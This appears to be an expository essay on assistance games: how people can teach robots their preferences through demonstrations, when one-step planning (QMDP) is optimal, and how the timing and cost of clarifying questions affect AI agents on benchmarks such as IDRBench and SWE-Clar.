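When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to Alice and one staple and one paperclip are worth 1, so an expert makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If Alice makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. This is an example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' third theorem, that in some games behaving like an expert is not the person's best response to a robot that responds as well as possible to an expert.

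### When to make one of each

Given how the robot responds, Alice is really choosing between 92 paperclips, 51 of each and 92 staples, as Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out. These are worth 92θ, 51 and 92(1 − θ). The middle option is best when 51 is at least as large as both of the others, which gives

$$\frac{41}{92} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{51}{92}$$

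or roughly 0.446 to 0.554. If θ is outside that range, she should make two of the item she prefers.

Knowing that Alice follows this rule gives the robot no reason to change its own behaviour. If she makes two paperclips, its average θ is now 0.777, so making 90 paperclips looks even better than before. If she makes one of each, its average is still 1/2, so its best choice is the same. Neither Alice nor the robot can do better by changing strategy alone.

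Alice can also teach too much. Suppose that she makes one of each whenever θ is within w of 1/2. The expected total is then 51 × 2w for the middle range plus 92(3/4 − w − w²) for the rest, which simplifies to

$$69 + 10w - 92w^2$$

The total is highest at w = 5/92, the rule above, and falls back to 69 at w = 10/92. If Alice made one of each for the whole middle third of values, the total would be 68.11, which is worse than if she had ignored what the robot learns from her choice.

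| Situation | Expected total |
|---|---|
| The robot learns nothing from Alice | 51.5 |
| Alice makes one of each in the middle third | 68.11 |
| Alice acts as an expert | 69 |
| Alice follows the best teaching rule | 69.27 |
| The robot knows θ | 69.28 |

The third theorem holds in this game, but it makes little difference to the total. Seeing an expert at work adds 17.5, and deliberate teaching adds another 0.27. That leaves the pair only 0.006 short of what they would get if the robot knew θ. Alice loses nearly all of that 0.006 on her own two items, by making one of each. So even if she had begun by acting as an expert, staying all afternoon to answer every question could raise the total by at most 0.28.

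These numbers are sensitive to what the robot can make. Suppose it could make 70 of each instead of 50. An expert's two paperclips still raise the robot's average θ to 3/4, but 90 paperclips are then worth only 67.5, less than the value of 70 of each. The robot therefore makes 70 of each whatever Alice does, and the expected total is 71.5. Alice has no reason to teach, because her demonstration never changes the robot's choice. Each is responding as well as possible to the other, so neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

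They can do better if both change at once. Alice makes two of a kind only when θ is below 21/92 or above 71/92, and the robot responds to two of a kind by making 90 more of that kind. The expected total is then 75.79, compared with 75.94 if the robot knew θ. Again, neither could gain by changing alone. Hadfield-Menell calls such a pair of strategies a pedagogic equilibrium and proves with a different example that some of these equilibria are worse than others.

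The extra 4.29 comes from changing how Alice behaves and how the robot interprets her behavior. The robot still learns first and acts second, and for either version of Alice this does as well as optimal assistance.

### Teaching a robot its way around a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared expert and instructive demonstrations in a larger problem, using simulated people. In the first half of the game, the simulated person steers a robot around a grid, and the robot's learning algorithm takes the moves as input. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. A square's reward is a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each based on the square's distance from a fixed point. Both players know where these points are, but only the person knows the weights, which make up θ.

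The robot used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour by assuming that people are exponentially more likely to take paths with higher reward. The expert drove straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there. In one example, the robot learned little from this beyond the location of that square. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate of the rewards across the grid was much more accurate.

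To find an instructive path, the researchers needed a shortcut, because working out the person's exact best response was too expensive. When rewards are linear in the features, any two policies that collect the same features on average are worth the same. A robot that expects an expert will therefore try to collect the features it saw the person collect. So the instructive demonstrator computes φ_θ, the feature totals the robot would expect to see if the weights were θ, and chooses the path τ that maximises

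$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward collected along the path. The second penalizes a path whose features would mislead the robot. The parameter η, which the researchers tuned in advance, sets the balance between the two. When η is zero, the demonstrator is an expert.

They drew 500 random sets of weights for each number of features and tried both demonstrators on every set. They measured the robot's regret against a robot that knew the weights, how much the paths implied by the inferred reward differed from those implied by the true one (the KL divergence), and how far the inferred rewards were from the true rewards. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages.

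| Measure (lower is better) | Features | Expert | Instructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Regret | 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference between paths | 3 | 5.53 | 0.1 |
| Difference between paths | 10 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance from true rewards | 3 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Distance from true rewards | 10 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The instructive demonstrations were better on every measure, and the improvement was much larger than in the office game. One likely reason is that the robot starts its own turn from a random square, so it needs to know about parts of the grid that an expert has no reason to visit. With 10 features, the rewards the robot inferred were almost as far from the true ones as after an expert's demonstration, but its regret was nearly three quarters lower. Apparently the robot had learned the parts of the reward that affected its choices.

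The comparison favours the instructive demonstrator in two ways. First, the demonstrator chose its paths knowing which algorithm the robot would use, which few real users would know. Second, regret covers only what the robot does afterwards, so it leaves out the reward the demonstrator gave up while teaching, whereas the total in the office game includes the reward Alice gives up.

The experiment shows that a first phase of fixed length can be much more valuable if the person uses it to teach. It doesn't compare two-phase robots with interleaved ones, because in every condition the robot stops learning when it takes control. The robot's regret is an upper limit on what it could have gained by continuing to learn in the second half. That limit is 0.2 with 3 features and 4.3 with 10 after an instructive demonstration, compared with 11.3 and 16.1 after an expert's, so continued learning could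 have helped far more after an expert's demonstration.

### Do people teach?

The robot's algorithm treats a person as though she didn't know anyone was watching. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said most people would probably behave differently if they knew their new robot was watching them. He and his colleagues had already predicted that experienced users would give demonstrations designed to help the robot learn quickly.

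Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested this with people in *Showing versus Doing*. They modelled a teacher who prefers paths that would lead an observer who expects ordinary efficient behaviour to infer the right reward. Alice reasons the same way when she makes one of each. In their first experiment, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. Some were paid a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Any path to the goal eventually reveals which goal it is, but some reveal it earlier. For two of the goals, people paid for their partner's performance took the more revealing path on 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people paid for reaching the goal.

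In the second experiment, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous. People doing the task took efficient routes. People showing it wandered across the safe colours, sometimes going back and forth between them, and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. A standard learning algorithm that did not account for teaching recovered the true rewards better from the paths of people showing the task.

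These results support the prediction, but they don't show how often people teach without being asked, because Ho and colleagues told these participants to show the task and paid them according to how well someone else learned from it. Participants also gave up little by teaching, since safe tiles carried no penalty and the two groups in the second experiment won the same number of points. Alice, however, has to give up part of her own reward whenever she makes one of each.

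A person who wanted to teach as much as possible could go further and stop demonstrating. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described someone who ignores the maze in front of her and uses her moves as a code for her preferences. Such a code can carry far more information than a demonstration, but a robot that decodes it wrongly could do almost anything.

In the office game, suppose Alice and the robot agree that two staples mean "make paperclips", but the robot then forgets the agreement and reads her move as an expert demonstration. They end up with 92 of the item she likes less, for an expected total of 23, which is less than half of what they would get if the robot ignored her.

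Mistakes in an ordinary demonstration tend to do less harm, since people are most likely to choose the wrong item when they hardly care which one they get. If θ is 0.48 and Alice makes two paperclips by mistake, the total is 44.2, compared with 47.8 for two staples.

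## Block building in which one move reveals the goal

In the office game, Alice had to give up a little reward to teach the robot. In some jobs, she can teach it without losing any, because she has several useful things to do and can choose which to do first. If the robot knows that she uses this choice to inform it, her next move can reveal exactly what she wants. In July 2026, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac showed in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a very simple way of planning is optimal in such games.

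### Two shapes with the same beginning

In the example, Alice and a robot take turns placing four blocks. Alice wants one of two shapes, and the robot doesn't know which. One is an L, three blocks high with a fourth block at its side. The other, the squat shape, is two blocks high. Alice doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces, as long as it is upright.

The robot learns nothing about the goal from Alice's first block, because both shapes begin with a block. Both shapes have a block on top of the first and another beside it, so the robot can safely lay either. Lazarski and Fisac have it lay the one on top. Alice and the robot then have one block each left to lay. The L needs one more on top and one at the side, while the squat shape needs two at the side. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each misplaced block earns −1.

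| Alice's block | Robot's block | Reward if she wants the squat shape | Reward if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

The robot sees where Alice puts her block before it lays its own. If it also knew which shape she wanted, they would always earn 2.

### The most a literal observer can infer

A literal robot assumes that Alice builds as she would alone, the way the expert did in the office game. If she wants the squat shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the L, she can lay the last two blocks in either order, so she puts the first of them at the side half the time.

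Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants the squat shape. If she puts her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b)\times \tfrac12} \;=\; \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is the highest belief in the squat shape that a literal robot can reach after one move. Lazarski and Fisac call it an inference ceiling. A more rational Alice can't raise it, because the formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake. Lazarski also stresses this point in her undergraduate thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (2026). Mistakes lower the ceiling because they make her move weaker evidence of her goal. For example, a block at the side would be weaker evidence for the squat shape if Alice misplaced her block one time in five when she wanted that shape.

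Suppose b = 0.2 and Alice wants the squat shape. If she puts her block at the side, the robot's belief that she does rises to 0.4/1.2 = 1/3. A second block at the side then has an expected reward of 2 × 1/3 = 0.67, and a block on top has 2 × 2/3 = 1.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes an L. If Alice puts her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the L and finishes it with a block at the side, so she gets an L either way.

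The same happens whenever b is below 1/3, because 2b/(1+b) is then below one half. Lazarski and Fisac call the robot incorrigible in these cases because Alice has no move that would correct it.

The literal robot's arithmetic is correct, however. If Alice builds as though she were alone, a block at the side comes from someone who wants an L twice as often as from someone who wants the squat shape (0.4 against 0.2). The expected reward is then 1.6, and no other robot policy could do better with this Alice. To recover the other 0.4, Alice has to behave differently and the robot has to interpret her differently, as in the version of the office game where the robot could make 70 of each.

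To generalize the ceiling, suppose a person working alone has k equally good next moves for one goal and m for another. A move that is good for both multiplies the odds of the first goal by m/k. Here k = 1 and m = 2, so a block at the side doubles the odds of the squat shape. If k and m are equal, the move leaves the odds unchanged.

### From an isolated person to a robot that expects teaching

To get past the ceiling, Lazarski and Fisac have the robot reason through a chain of imagined players. With b = 0.2, the chain runs as follows:

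1. The isolated Alice ignores the robot. She puts her block at the side if she wants the squat shape, and in either place if she wants the L.
2. The literal robot assumes that it is watching the isolated Alice. It usually chooses the better reply but sometimes makes mistakes, with the probability of each reply proportional to e raised to its expected reward. If Alice puts her block at the side, it also puts its block there with probability 0.34. If she puts hers on top, it puts its own there with probability 0.12.
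3. The teaching Alice knows that the literal robot behaves this way and picks the move with the higher expected total. For the squat shape, the side is worth 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 and the top is worth −2 × 0.12 = −0.24, so she chooses the side. For the L, the side is worth 1.32 and the top 1.76, so she chooses the top.
4. The robot that expects teaching assumes that it is watching the teaching Alice. A block at the side now means the squat shape, and a block on top means the L. In both cases it completes the right shape, for a reward of 2.

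Only the last robot exists. The other three players are models that it uses to interpret Alice. She needs to move as the teaching Alice would, but she doesn't have to go through this reasoning herself.

The third step works only because the literal robot makes mistakes. If it always chose its best reply, Alice would end up with an L whichever move she made, so both moves would be worth the same to her and her choice would carry no information. But the literal robot is more likely to build the squat shape by accident after a block at the side than after one on top, so Alice does better to put her block on top when she wants the L. This advantage shrinks as mistakes become rarer. If the literal robot is ten times as sensitive to differences in reward, the advantage falls from 0.44 to 0.0025, though a perfectly rational Alice would still act on it.

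In the block example, the robot that expects Alice to teach always puts its block at the side, since both shapes need one there after her teaching move. A robot that inferred nothing about her goal and always put its block at the side would do just as well.

In the kitchen, the robot has to use Alice's choice of ingredient as a signal. A stew needs both flour and onions, which Alice can take out in either order, and a cake needs flour but no onions. The robot gives cake a probability of 0.2 and has to fetch the bowl for a cake or the pot for a stew. A literal robot that sees flour raises its belief in cake to 1/3 and still fetches the pot. It also fetches the pot after onions, so neither ingredient makes it choose the bowl. But it is more likely to fetch the bowl by mistake after flour than after onions. The teaching Alice therefore takes out flour for a cake and onions for a stew. A robot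 that expects this always fetches the right vessel, which raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 1.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already used a cooking game to study people who teach and robots that expect teaching. In one of their examples, Alice wants soup, but the robot believes that she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects teaching infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. A literal robot that sees the same moves doesn't infer this.

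With four recipes and a simulated person who made occasional mistakes, the teaching pair cooked the right meal 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for a literal robot paired with a person who ignored its inferences. When the simulated person made many more mistakes, the rates fell to 29 and 24 percent. Fisac and colleagues had to solve the whole game backwards from the end to find the teaching pair's strategy.

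### Planning as though doubt lasted one step

Lazarski and Fisac avoid that computation by adapting an old approximation for decision problems with hidden information. It is called QMDP, and *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits it to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, who introduced it in 1995. The planner assumes that it will know everything after its next action, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains. In an assistance problem, the value of an action a is then

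$$Q(b,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q(s,a;\theta)$$

where Q(s, a; θ) is the reward from taking action a now and then following the best plan for someone who knows θ. The planner can work out each of these values by solving an ordinary decision problem with no hidden information. The result is never lower than the true value, because it assumes a separate best plan for each θ, while a real robot may have to follow one plan without knowing θ.

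QMDP's estimate can be much too high. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can either guess a hidden state or wait, and can earn at most 0.5 on average. QMDP assumes that the state will be known after one wait, so it values waiting at γ, the discount factor, which is close to 1 in most problems. The planner therefore chooses to wait, although waiting doesn't help.

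The same thing can happen in the first kitchen example, where Alice's first move was worth waiting for but left the robot unsure of her goal. The true value of waiting was 0.6, but QMDP would value it at 1. After she took out flour, QMDP would still value another wait at 1, compared with 0.5 for fetching the bowl. If waiting is free, a robot using QMDP will keep waiting as long as it has any doubt about her goal.

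A QMDP planner also assigns no value to asking a question, because it plans as if it will learn the answer anyway. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) acknowledges that the method therefore does badly when a robot needs to gather information on purpose, but still recommends it for robots that help a person who is steering them.

### Games in which the approximation is exact

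In the block game, the robot's doubt really does disappear after Alice's next move, so the optimistic assumption is true. Lazarski and Fisac call games of this kind action-separable. Let V(s; θ) be the most that the pair can earn from state s if the robot also knows θ. A game is action-separable in a given state, for a given prior, if it meets two conditions:

- Every goal has its own signals. The teaching Alice's best moves for one goal are never among her best moves for another.
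- Signalling costs nothing. After any of these moves, the pair can still earn V(s; θ) if the robot replies as well as possible.

The block game meets both conditions. The side is the only best move for the squat shape, and the top is the only best move for the L. Either move can lead to a reward of 2. The office game fails the second condition because Alice sometimes gives up reward to make one of each.

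Lazarski and Fisac's theorem is that, in an action-separable game, the teaching Alice and the robot that expects teaching are an optimal pair. The proof compares them with a pair in which the robot knows θ:

1. No pair can earn more than V(s; θ). A robot that knows θ can always ignore this knowledge and copy a robot that doesn't.
2. Suppose that Alice's goal is θ and she makes one of her best moves for it. A perfectly rational teaching Alice would never make that move for another goal, so the robot becomes certain of θ.
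3. The robot now replies as it would if it had known θ all along. Because signalling costs nothing, they earn V(s; θ).
4. This holds for every θ, so the pair reaches the upper limit whatever Alice wants, and no other pair can do better on average.

Neither Alice nor the robot can gain by changing strategy alone. They share the same reward, so a change that helped one of them would let the pair earn more than the upper limit.

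Here both the gap and the regret are zero, which is a stronger result than a zero gap alone. In the pie example with two unreliable letters, the gap was also zero, but the robot still earned 0.21 less than one that knew θ.

### Finding the signals

Lazarski and Fisac also give an algorithm that checks whether a game is action-separable. It computes the literal robot's noisy reply to each of Alice's possible moves, then uses these replies to find the teaching Alice's best moves for each goal. If a move is best for two goals, or if a best move would reduce the reward, the algorithm reports failure. Otherwise, it returns a list that assigns each signalling move to one goal. The robot looks up Alice's move in this list and acts on the matching goal.

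The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of moves available to Alice times the number available to the robot. With ten goals and five moves each for Alice and the robot, that is about 250 combinations. Searching every possible pair of strategies for the same single round would mean checking 5^10 × 5^5, or about 30 billion, pairs. The count of 250 excludes the work of computing the values for a robot that knows θ. In a long game, computing them requires solving an ordinary decision problem for each goal, which is still much easier than planning under uncertainty.

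This speed is possible only because each goal in an action-separable game has its own signal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even for games with a single round, it is NP-hard to find a pair of strategies guaranteed to earn more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible reward. The proof uses games in which Alice's moves serve only as signals and there are fewer moves than goals. Some goals then have to share a signal, and the hard part is deciding which ones.

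### A signal that is also work

A questioning phase takes time before any work gets done, whereas in the block game Alice signals her goal with a block she had to lay anyway. If b = 0.2 and Alice builds as though she were alone, asking her which shape she wants would raise the expected reward from 1.6 to 2, minus any penalty for asking, so the question is worthwhile if the penalty is below 0.4. A robot that expects Alice to teach gets 2 without asking, provided that she does teach. Asking first does equally well if there is no penalty for it.

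Alice's move also changes the physical situation, so it doesn't belong to a "communicative" first phase in Shah's sense.

The last two blocks are two-phase because the robot watches, then acts, and learns nothing afterward. The whole build is not two-phase, because the robot lays the second block before it has learned anything. A two-phase robot would have to skip that turn, so Alice would lay three of the four blocks instead of two. Whether this matters depends on how much she minds the extra work or the delay. The interleaved robot risks nothing by laying its first block early, because both shapes include it.

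### Slips, ties and shared signals

The theorem assumes that Alice is perfectly rational. Suppose the teaching Alice sometimes makes mistakes, and chooses each move with probability proportional to e raised to β times its value. If β = 5, she puts her block at the side 99 percent of the time when she wants the squat shape and 10 percent of the time when she wants the L. When b = 0.2, seeing a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the squat shape to 0.71, so it builds that shape. If β = 1, she puts her block at the side 71 percent of the time for the squat shape and 39 percent for the L. The robot's belief then rises only to 0.31, and it builds an L, as the literal robot would.

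Lazarski and Fisac show that the problem gets worse for priors below 1/3 if the imagined literal robot makes fewer mistakes. Alice's own β must then grow exponentially to keep her signal clear. They tested their method without human participants, by calculating the robot's beliefs for a range of priors and levels of rationality.

Alice might not be teaching. If she builds as though she were alone while the robot expects teaching, the expected reward at b = 0.2 is 1.2, compared with 1.6 for the literal robot. More generally, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that wrongly expects teaching does worse than one that wrongly expects none. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching at least responds more to what the person does, which gives her more control over the result.

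The method can also miss a signal that would have worked. If cake and stew both need flour and butter, and Alice can take out either first, the literal robot learns nothing from her choice and replies the same way to both. The teaching Alice then has no reason to prefer one, so the algorithm reports failure. But if she and the robot had agreed that flour first means cake and butter first means stew, the robot would always fetch the right vessel. The opposite agreement would work just as well, and the reasoning gives no basis for choosing between them. Fisac and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a red and a blue button that ask for a red and a blue object. People would probably expect the colours to match, but the reverse convention would also work.

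Lazarski and Fisac leave open what to do when one move is best for several goals. If Alice might want either cake or pancakes, taking out flour wouldn't show which. The robot would still be uncertain, so the theorem wouldn't apply, even though both dishes need the bowl and the robot could fetch it without any loss. The robot might have to tell the two goals apart later, and no multi-step version of the algorithm exists yet.

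When there are more goals than moves, some goals must share the same move. For example, in the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, a player's next block can't show which house the player wants to build.

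## Questions that cost something and may never matter

In the block game, Alice showed the robot what she wanted by laying a block that she had to lay anyway. Most questions take extra time to answer, and the situations they concern may never arise. On TalkRL, Shah imagined a household robot that tries to learn its owner's entire reward function as soon as she switches it on. It asks what time she likes to eat dinner, which is reasonable. Later it asks what colour she would paint her house if she ever wanted to, and then where she would like to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All three questions are relevant to θ, because a reward function covers every situation that could arise. A person wouldn't ask the last one, because aliens probably won't arrive.

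Shah's explanation was that in a reward learner, the module that plans actions predicts which situations will arise, but it doesn't choose the questions. An assistant that plans questions and actions together can wait to ask about the Martians until it has some reason to expect them.

But the best two-phase robot wouldn't ask about Martians either, because it can forecast the year ahead before it chooses its questions. It can't, however, wait to see whether Alice decides to paint the house, and the gap between it and an optimal assistant depends on how much waiting would help.

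### What waiting is worth

Suppose m situations might arise, each independently with probability p. For each one, the robot can ask Alice a separate question. If the situation arises, having the answer raises the reward by v compared with acting without it. Otherwise, the answer is useless. Asking each question reduces the reward by c, which is less than v. Alice is always available, and the robot notices each situation in time to ask about it.

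A robot that asks a question at the start loses c for certain and gains v with probability p, so its expected gain from asking is pv − c. If that is negative, the robot does better not to ask. The best two-phase policy therefore has an expected reward of m times the larger of 0 and pv − c.

A robot that waits to ask until a situation arises loses c only then, so its expected reward is mp(v − c). No policy can do better, because an answer raises the reward only if the robot has asked and the situation arises. Each question therefore adds at most p(v − c) to the expected reward.

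Subtracting one from the other gives the gap for each situation:

- If pv is at least c, the gap is p(v − c) − (pv − c) = c(1 − p). The two-phase robot asks, and it wastes the question whenever the situation doesn't arise.
- If pv is less than c, the gap is p(v − c). The two-phase robot doesn't ask, and it has no answer when the situation does arise.

The gap is always the smaller of these two quantities, so for all m situations

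$$\text{gap} = m \cdot \min\{\,c(1-p),\; p(v-c)\,\}$$

As p rises, c(1 − p) falls and p(v − c) grows. They are equal at p = c/v, where the gap per situation is largest, at c(1 − c/v), and the two-phase robot does equally well whether or not it asks. The gap per situation is never more than c, but the total gap grows in proportion to m.

The table shows the expected reward per situation for c = 1 and v = 10.

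| Probability p | Ask every question first | Best two-phase robot | Ask on need | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Dinner belongs in the top row, because Alice eats every day. In the bottom row, a robot that asks about everything earns 0.99 less than one that asks only when the need arises. The first robot could recover 0.9 of that 0.99 by choosing better questions, while still asking them before it acts.

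Gaps as small as 0.09 add up because a household has far more rare situations than common ones. Suppose ten unusual things happen to Alice in an average year. They might come from a list of 100 possibilities, each with probability 0.1, or from a list of a million, each with probability 0.00001. In both cases the two-phase robot can't gain anything by asking in advance, and it misses a net gain of 9 on each of the ten, for a total gap of 90.

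The gap is much smaller when one answer covers many situations. Suppose ten of the situations are meals that might contain nuts, and the robot only needs to know whether Alice is allergic. If it asks first, it expects to earn 10 × 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 9. If it waits until the first such meal, it asks with probability 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, so it expects to earn 10 − 0.65 = 9.35. The gap is 0.35, compared with 9 if each meal needed its own question. A robot that has to ask first should therefore prefer broad questions to narrow ones.

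It also helps if questions burden Alice less at the start, when she has sat down with the robot, than later, when they interrupt her. Suppose an early question takes 0.2 off the value and a late one still takes off 1. At p = 0.5, asking early is worth 4.8 and asking only when needed is worth 4.5, so the best robot of any kind asks early and the gap is zero. At p = 0.1, asking early is worth 0.8 and asking only when needed is worth 0.9, so the gap falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

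### Costly questions that can still come first

The envelope proof fails when questions cost something, but the gap can still be zero, as the top row of the table shows. In general, a two-phase robot ties with the best robot of any kind under these conditions:

- The world is deterministic and the robot knows its starting state, so it can calculate the result of every action.
- Rewards are undiscounted, and a question costs the same whenever the robot asks it.
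- Asking takes no time.
- Acting reveals nothing about θ, and Alice's answers don't depend on when the robot asks.
- The job ends after a finite number of steps.

To prove this, take any policy π that interleaves questions with actions, and give a second robot the following procedure.

1. Before it touches anything, the second robot works through π on paper. Where π calls for a physical action, the robot adds the action to a list and calculates the state that would follow. The world is deterministic, so the calculation is exact.
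2. Where π calls for a question, the robot really asks it and loses c. Alice gives the answer she would have given later, and the robot continues its calculation with that answer.
3. When it reaches the end of the job on paper, it carries out the actions on the list.

The robot following π and the robot with the list ask the same questions, hear the same answers and take the same actions in the same order. Moving a penalty to an earlier step doesn't change an undiscounted total, so they earn the same reward. The robot with the list is two-phase, and this argument works for any π, so the gap is zero.

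In this procedure, the robot asks only the questions π would have asked, not every possible question. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want an apple, blueberry or cherry pie, and each question costs 0.1. An interleaved robot rolls out the crust and asks "Apple?", then asks "Blueberry?" only if she says no. It needs the second question two times in three, so its questions cost 0.167 on average. The robot with the list has the same average cost, because it also hears the answer to "Apple?" before deciding whether to ask again. Always asking both questions would cost 0.2.

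Free questions are therefore sufficient for a zero gap, but they aren't necessary.

Step 1 fails when chance affects what the robot will find. Suppose the shop has cherries on half of all days, and the robot has to decide whether to ask Alice how sweet she likes her cherries. The interleaved robot goes to the shop and asks only if it finds some. The two-phase robot has to decide before it goes, and with c = 1 and v = 10 it does 0.5 worse on average. Step 1 also fails if the shelf is already empty but the robot hasn't seen it, because the robot still can't calculate what it will find.

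Chance makes learning a person's goals first worse than optimal assistance only if it affects which questions are worth asking. If the oven takes either 40 or 45 minutes to brown the crust, the robot can write "bake until brown" on its list, because each question is equally useful in both cases.

Discounting breaks the last part of the proof, where the penalty moves to an earlier step. Suppose the robot is certain to need an answer n steps into the job. A robot that asks at that point earns γ^n(v − c), and one that asks at the start earns γ^n v − c. These are the earlier formulas with γ^n in place of p. With γ = 0.99, an answer needed after 69 steps has the same gap as a situation that arises half the time, and one needed after 229 steps has the same gap as a situation that arises one time in ten. The formulas match because discounting by γ is mathematically the same as the job having a probability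 of 1 − γ of ending at each step. If the job ends before step n, the robot that asked at the start asked a question it didn't need to ask.

If asking takes time, a robot that asks first also delays work that didn't depend on the answers. At γ = 0.99, a task worth 10 is worth 9.51 if the robot first spends five steps on questions. Even without discounting, the delay matters if there is a deadline. An interleaved robot can put the potatoes on and ask Alice about the gravy while they boil, but a two-phase robot has to ask about the gravy before it starts the potatoes, so dinner may be late.

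### A fixed number of questions

Designers often limit the number of questions an agent can ask, whether or not they also penalize each question. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which responds to ambiguous queries, has both constraints. It asks the user to clarify only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty, and it can ask only up to a fixed number of questions per query. In one setting, the episode ends when the agent answers, so the agent is two-phase. In another, a simulated user can correct the answer and let the agent try again, so the agent can still learn after acting.

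Under a limit, a question with no penalty still isn't free, because asking it leaves fewer for later. Suppose that c = 0, v = 10, and there are ten situations with p = 0.1 each. A two-phase robot that may ask B questions has to pick B situations in advance, so it earns Bpv. A robot that asks on need can use its questions on the situations that arise. If N is the number that do, it earns

$$v \cdot \mathbb{E}[\min(N, B)]$$

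| Questions allowed | Ask first | Ask on need | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.51 | 5.51 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 9.15 | 7.15 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 9.85 | 6.85 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

On average, only one of the ten situations arises, and more than two arise just 7 percent of the time. A robot that can wait to ask until a situation arises therefore does almost as well with two questions as with ten, while a two-phase robot, which must ask before it acts, needs all ten to do as well.

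When some situations matter more than others, a robot that asks questions as needed also has to decide whether to save them. Suppose it has one question left. Alice will certainly choose a tablecloth, and learning her preference is worth 4. With probability 0.5 she will also host a wedding lunch, and learning her preference for that is worth 10. If the robot hears whether there is a wedding before it has to lay the tablecloth, it can ask about the lunch if there is one and about the tablecloth otherwise, for an expected value of 7. A two-phase robot has to ask before it hears, so it does best to ask about the lunch, for an expected value of 5, and the gap is 2. But if the first robot has to lay the tablecloth before it hears about the wedding, it should save its question, because asking about the lunch has an expected value of 5 and asking about the tablecloth is worth only 4. Both robots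 then earn 5 in expectation, so the gap is zero.

In a deterministic world, a limit on the number of questions changes nothing, because the robot with the list asks exactly as many questions as the policy it copies.

### Agents that ask early and agents that ask later

Researchers have begun to run this comparison on AI agents built from language models. In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that research a topic on the web and write a long report. They shortened detailed research requests so that each left out some of what the user wanted, and used a report that matched the original request as the target. Another language model, which could see the target report, played the user and answered the agent's questions. An agent could ask once while planning, three times while researching and once while writing.

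On 30 of the tasks, Feng and colleagues compared agents that could ask questions at every stage with agents that could ask at only one. Each score is out of 100 and averages five measures of how well the agent's report matched the target.

| When the agent could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| While planning only | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| While researching only | 75.27 | 57.69 |
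| While writing only | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| At every stage | 78.39 | 63.23 |

Both models did best when they could ask throughout. But those agents had up to five chances to ask, while agents that could ask only during planning had one, so the difference may come entirely from the number of questions rather than their timing. For Gemini, the one chance during planning produced 44 percent of the improvement from asking throughout, and for Llama it produced 91 percent. Three chances during the research improved results less than one chance at the start. When Feng and colleagues ran seven models on all 100 of their tasks, being allowed to ask lowered the score in about a fifth of cases.

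In October 2026, a larger comparison on programming tasks gave the opposite result. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and can question a language model that plays the client and knows all the requirements. Another model checks the client's replies before the agent sees them. The agent passes a task only if its software passes every test.

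Li and colleagues ran two cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, under two rules. The first let the agent ask as much as it liked, but only before it started coding. The second let it alternate between asking and coding. They also ran both models without a client and, separately, with the complete requirements from the start.

| What the agent could do | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
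| Ask nothing | 6% | 5% |
| Ask before and during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Ask only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Read the complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Luna passed 30 tasks only when it had to ask first, and 7 only when it could also ask later. For Flash, the numbers were 29 and 3.

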